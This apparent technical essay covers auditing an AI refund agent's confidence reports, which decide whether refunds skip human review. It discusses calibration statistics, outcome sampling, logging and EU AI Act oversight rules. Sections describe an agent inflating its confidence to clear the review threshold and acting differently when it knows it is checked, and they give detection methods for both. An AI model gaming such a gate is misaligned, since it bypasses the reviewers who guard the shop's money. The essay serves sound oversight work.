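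Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, prove that binning can hide errors in this way but can never exaggerate them, if there is enough data to ignore chance. They also prove that for any choice of bins there is a possible set of outcomes for which the binned error is zero and the true error is at least 0.49, on a scale from 0 to 1. In an experiment, they adjusted the confidence of an image classifier with Platt scaling, which fits a smooth curve to recorded outcomes, and measured the result on 25,000 photographs. With 15 bins the calibration error seemed to be about 0.02, but finer bins showed that it was at least twice that.

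Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020), in *Distribution-free binary classification*, ask when anyone can guarantee calibration without assumptions about the data. They prove that methods such as Platt scaling can't offer such a guarantee, however many outcomes they learn from, because they give every different score a different new score and so leave the auditor with the same one-off values. Sorting scores into a fixed number of bins and reporting each bin's success rate does work. If there are B bins and a bin holds N outcomes with variance V, then with probability 1 − α every bin's true success rate is within

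√(2V ln(3B/α) ÷ N) + 3 ln(3B/α) ÷ N

of the observed one. Suppose the shop has three levels, 1,000 outcomes in each, and ten failures among the "high" refunds. With α at 5%, the margin for "high" is 2.6 percentage points. If the same 3,000 outcomes were spread evenly over the 101 values of a 0–100 scale, each value would have about 30, and the margin at the same success rate would be about 95 points, which rules out almost nothing.

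The formula is conservative, and an ordinary binomial calculation for one level also needs no assumption about which kinds of refund came in. With 10 failures in 1,000, the binomial calculation gives a lower limit of 98.3% on the success rate, less than a point below the observed 99%. An operator should set the limit with that calculation and use the formula only to understand the effect of dividing the data.

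Both theorems are weaker arguments for using words instead of numbers than they seem. A model that states a whole number from 0 to 100 is using a finite set of categories, and usually only a few of them. An auditor can calculate a separate success rate for each common value, as with three words, and pool the rare ones. The impossibility result matters for gates that use token probabilities or other continuous scores. For those, Kumar and colleagues suggest fitting a smooth curve first and then replacing the scores in each bin with their average. This needs fewer outcomes than estimating each bin separately and produces a score that an auditor can check.

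Binning also doesn't verify that every "high" refund has at least a 98% chance of success, as the shop's definition requires. An audit of the "high" label can verify only the average chance of success across those refunds.

With either format, an operator who checks the success rate every week and stops as soon as it passes is more likely to see a pass by luck than one who checks only once. The shop can avoid this by fixing the sample size in advance or by using limits that stay valid however often somebody looks. Gupta and colleagues provide such limits. For the 1,000 "high" refunds, they are about twice as wide as the margin above.

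### What a word leaves out of the record

If nobody has defined "high", no outcome can contradict it. Defining the word fixes this, but other losses remain.

An audit of confidence ranges can miss some overconfidence. Suppose an agent's reported confidence for 1,000 refunds averages 99.2%, so it expects 8 failures, but 20 occur. If the reports were accurate, 20 or more failures would happen only about once in 4,000 audits, so the agent is almost certainly overconfident. If it had instead reported "high (98–100%)" for every refund, the same 20 failures would give a 98% success rate, which is within the range. The numeric reports were more precise, and the auditor could test them with all the data at once.

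A good average can also hide a bad subgroup, as it did when routine refunds outnumbered disputed ones. The auditor then has to split the actions at each confidence level by type of action, size of payment or kind of customer. Each subgroup needs its own outcome data, and some will look bad by chance. If 20 subgroups are all exactly as good as promised and each has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, there is a 64% chance of at least one. Numeric reports still require this work, but they also let the auditor split a level by the reported number, and the refunds reported at 98% are an obvious place to start.

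Near misses are also harder to find in a log that records only low, medium or high. Suppose reviewers stopped 40 wrong refunds in a month, and 12 of them had reports between 97% and 98%. A slight upward drift in the agent's reports would have let those 12 through, and an operator who can see the numbers can act before that happens. In the categorical log, all 12 are marked "medium", along with refunds the agent rated at 90%.

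Finally, an auditor can replay a log of words at a new threshold only if that threshold falls between two levels. Suppose the cost of a wrong refund doubles to $400, which raises the threshold from 98% to 99%. If the log has numbers, the shop might find that 2,000 of last month's 5,000 "high" refunds had reports below 99% and that 98.5% of those succeeded. Each would now have an expected loss of $6 without review, so reviewing them for $4 each would have saved $4,000. With only words, the shop could work out only what happens if all 5,000 run without review or none do. The replay assumes that the agent would have reported the same numbers under the new threshold, which is doubtful if it has learned to aim for the old one.

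### Bunching above the cutoff

If an agent slightly raises its reports to get them over the threshold, a numeric log may contain too few reports just below the threshold and too many just above it.

Economists look for the same pattern when people may have adjusted a figure, such as their income, to qualify for a program. The density test that Justin McCrary published in 2008 draws a fine histogram of the figures, fits a smooth curve on each side of the cutoff, and checks whether the two curves reach the cutoff at the same height. Suppose the shop's agent reports to one decimal place, and 200 reports lie within half a point of 98%, with 60 below and 140 at or above. If a report were equally likely to fall on either side, a split this uneven would occur less than once in ten million. The test fits curves because the two sides needn't be equally likely. An agent with mostly easy work will report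 98.4% more often than 97.6% without any inflation.

The test requires reports that would be smoothly distributed if nobody had interfered with them, and language models' reports aren't. GPT-5.2 habitually answers 95, so with a threshold of 95 its reports would show a huge spike at the cutoff, and the test would indicate inflation even if the model had not been told about the gate. Whole-number reports would be a problem even without this habit, because they leave few points for fitting a curve between 98 and 100.

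The auditor therefore needs a comparison. In their experiment, Lovén and colleagues could compare selected reports with unselected ones. The shop could compare its agent's reports with those from a period when people reviewed everything, or change the threshold and see whether the spike moves with it. If it does, that is strong evidence of inflation. If it doesn't, the cause could be a preference for round numbers or inflation that the agent learned in training at the old threshold.

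Outcomes can help to show whether the agent has been raising 97% to 98% or rounding to 98% from both sides. Refunds reported at 98% should succeed about 97% of the time in the first case and about 98% of the time in the second. But distinguishing these rates takes about 1,400 outcomes for refunds reported at 98%, and a low success rate shows only that the agent is overconfident at that value, not why.

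Some inflation produces no bunching in the histogram. An agent that adds three points to every report shifts the whole histogram, and one that reports 100% instead of 97% skips the region the test examines. Both kinds of inflation still create a gap between stated and actual success rates.

When an agent reports only low, medium or high confidence, an auditor has no neighboring values to compare. Inflation appears only as a larger share of "high" reports and a lower success rate among them, and harder requests or a model update can also change either figure. The best check is probably to have an assessor with no stake in approval rate a random sample of the same proposals, then see whether the agent says "high" more often than the assessor does, particularly on proposals that failed.

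### Two audits of intelligence forecasts

Researchers have audited intelligence forecasts both with recorded numbers and without them, which makes a useful precedent.

*Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) examines forecasts made from 2005 to 2011 by a division of the Canadian government's strategic intelligence unit that covered the Middle East and Africa. The division recorded a probability out of ten for most of its forecasts, but only in internal versions of its reports. Its 15 analysts made 2,315 forecasts that didn't depend on some other event. About 16% of these used words such as "could" or "might" that were too vague for a number. Two outside experts determined what had happened, and agreed on 90% of the 50 cases they both judged. About a fifth of the numeric forecasts had no clear outcome, usually because the forecast was imprecise.

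That and a few other exclusions left 1,514 forecasts. The analysts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of them, and the AUROC was 0.94. The analysts were also underconfident, so events they had put at 75% happened more than 75% of the time. Mandel and Barnes found that moving each number one step or so toward 0 or 10 cut the typical calibration gap from 12.7 to 4.6 percentage points. The auditors could find and correct the underconfidence only because the division had kept its numbers.

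The correction would be dangerous for a gate that lets an agent act without review. It turns 9 out of 10 into 10 out of 10, and the scale has no values in between, so it can't separate reports just below a 98% threshold from those above it. Mandel and Barnes also fitted and tested the correction on the same forecasts, and they advise other organizations not to copy it without studying their own forecasts.

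Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012), in *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*, studied forecasts expressed only in words. They extracted 237 predicted events from 14 published documents, including two US National Intelligence Estimates. At least three readers then estimated the probability each document gave to its events, leaving aside their own opinions. Other people, who saw neither the documents nor those estimates, judged whether each event had happened.

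The readers' answers were correlated (0.70), but some readers took the same words as more confident than others did. One reader's answers averaged 71% and another's averaged 62%. One estimate described Turkey as "determined to eliminate" a Kurdish group's safe haven in northern Iraq. Three readers took this to mean a 70%, 50% and 30% chance that Turkey would do so, and the two people who judged the outcome disagreed about whether it had. Overall, when two judges both gave a definite answer, they agreed 79% of the time.

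| | Mandel and Barnes | Lehner and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the probabilities | the analysts' own numbers | readers' interpretations of words |
| Forecasts scored | 1,514 | 187 |
| Share with a clear outcome | 80% | 79% |
| Average squared calibration gap | 0.016 | 0.018 |
| Share of variation in outcomes explained | 76% | 28% |

Calibration was almost the same, so inferring numbers from words can give a sensible overall result. The large difference in the last row doesn't come from a fair comparison. The published documents mostly discussed uncertain events that their authors thought would happen, so most of the inferred probabilities were between 70% and 90%, which leaves little room to distinguish one event from another.

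For a gate, the nine-point difference between readers is the serious problem, since the shop's decision depends on whether a refund is at 97% or 98%. Lehner and colleagues also had to worry that readers who knew the outcomes would interpret the words differently. Their results for documents read in advance were about equally well calibrated, which is reassuring, but an operator can avoid the question by defining the words before the agent uses them. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, a follow-up to the Canadian audit, shows that this can work. It scored 2,013 forecasts by translating their probability words into numbers, and again found very good calibration with some underconfidence.

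A fifth of the events in both audits had no clear outcome, and better probabilities wouldn't have made them easier to score. An audit depends as much on the shop's definition of a successful refund, including the 30-day limit, as on its definition of "high".

### Outcomes of actions that nobody reviewed

Once a gate is running, the shop gets a verdict on every refund that a person reviews, but often hears nothing about the refunds the agent issues on its own. Customers will complain about receiving too little, but probably not about receiving too much. If the shop counts every refund without a complaint as correct, it will overestimate the agent's accuracy on the refunds it most needs to check.

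Suppose refunds marked "high" actually succeed 96% of the time and the shop hears about 40% of the failures. The recorded success rate will be 98.4%, so the level will pass an audit that requires 98%. More data will only make the shop surer of the wrong figure. The outcomes of reviewed refunds can't correct it, because those refunds were sent for review for being less certain.

The remedy is to check a random sample of the refunds that ran without review. Checking 313 refunds at $4 each costs $1,252, and the sample passes if it has at most two failures. The shop can afford this every month because the gate saves it $15,000 a month compared with reviewing every refund.

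The details of the sampling matter:

- Software should pick the sample at random after the agent has reported its confidence, so that the agent can't behave differently on refunds that someone will check.
- The checker shouldn't see the agent's confidence or know that the gate let the refund through. Someone who knows that a refund was rated "high" may be quicker to approve it.
- If the aim is to measure success, the check should come after the 30 days, when any reversals are on record. If a failure would be irreversible, the check has to come before the action runs.
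- A refund that nobody could judge should stay "unknown". Counting it as a success brings back the original problem.

If the shop checks a larger share of the refunds it worries about, it has to weight the results by the size of each group. Suppose it uses the wide "high" category and checks 200 of the 5,000 routine refunds and 300 of the 3,000 unusual ones. It finds no failures among the routine refunds and 9 among the unusual ones. The failure rate in the sample is 9 in 500, or 1.8%. But the 3% failure rate among the unusual refunds checked implies 90 expected failures among all 3,000, so the estimate for the whole category is 90 in 8,000, or 1.1%.

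Checkers also miss some failures. If they catch 80% of them, a true failure rate of 2% looks like 1.6%, and supporting a 98% success rate takes 186 checks that find no failures instead of 149. A second person can recheck part of the sample to estimate how many failures the first one misses.

Refunds that a reviewer refused never ran, so they have no outcome. The reviewer's verdict stands in for the outcome, and the log should mark it as a verdict.

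### What to log

An auditor can't recover what the gate didn't record. For each action, the log should contain:

- the time, the task it belongs to, the type of action and the amount at stake
- the exact proposal, before any reviewer changed it, and the records that the agent used
- the model's exact release, the prompt, the settings and the wording of the confidence question
- the agent's raw response, the level or number that the software extracted from it, and any token probabilities
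- the definition of each level, the threshold and the version of the rule in force at the time
- the gate's decision and the reason, including a missing report or a timeout
- whether the action was in the random sample, and its chance of being chosen
- who reviewed it, what they saw, how long they took, what they decided and what they changed
- the outcome, its date and who or what determined it

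If software converts a number into a word, the log should keep the number, because the word can be recreated from the number later but the number can't be recovered from the word. If the model produced the word directly, there is no number to keep. The shop can ask for one in a separate call, but should log it as a second report. In Kumaran's study, the words and numbers given for the same answers were often only weakly related, so the number may not explain why the agent said "high".

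The shop can use these records to rerun its validity screen and compare model versions without collecting new data. Software outside the agent should write the log, and the agent shouldn't be able to change it.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act has rules on logging and human oversight for systems it classes as high-risk, but they don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to August 2, 2028 for AI covered by the product laws in Annex I. The Annex III uses include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The rules would probably cover an agent that screens job applicants but not one that issues refunds.

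Systems already in use before those dates are covered only if their design later changes significantly. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by August 2, 2030. Replacing the model behind an agent might count as a significant design change and end an old system's exemption.

The logging rule on the European Commission's *Article 12* page requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its release, and oversee its operation. The rule lists specific contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces at a distance, and doesn't mention confidence reports. But it would be hard to monitor a confidence gate without recording the reports it acts on.

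The oversight rule on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires oversight to match the system's risks, autonomy and context, but doesn't require a person to approve every action. The people responsible must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it, and must stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. A confidence gate could be part of such oversight, but someone still has to monitor the actions that skip review. Remote biometric identification is again the exception, because two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exemptions for policing and border control. High confidence therefore can't replace that review.

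The European Commission's *Article 26* page says that an organization using a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must monitor how the system works. If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk as the law defines it, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that an organizational chart doesn't prove oversight. The evidence it asks for includes a named reviewer and an intervention trigger, which for a confidence gate is the threshold. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that recording inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions isn't enough to satisfy the logging rule, because many failures come from unclear delegation or from oversight that nobody exercised. That is an interpretation of the law,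 but it supports logging what reviewers saw and did.

Technical standards may eventually settle some of the details, but neither the international standard on AI logging nor its European counterpart was final as of June, according to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026).

Users of high-risk systems must keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other laws provide otherwise. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* reproduces this minimum for providers. Six months would be too short for some audits. An audit of the shop's supplier payouts, for example, would need about two and a half years of outcomes. The shop should therefore keep at least the reports, decisions and outcomes for longer, with personal details removed where data protection law requires it.
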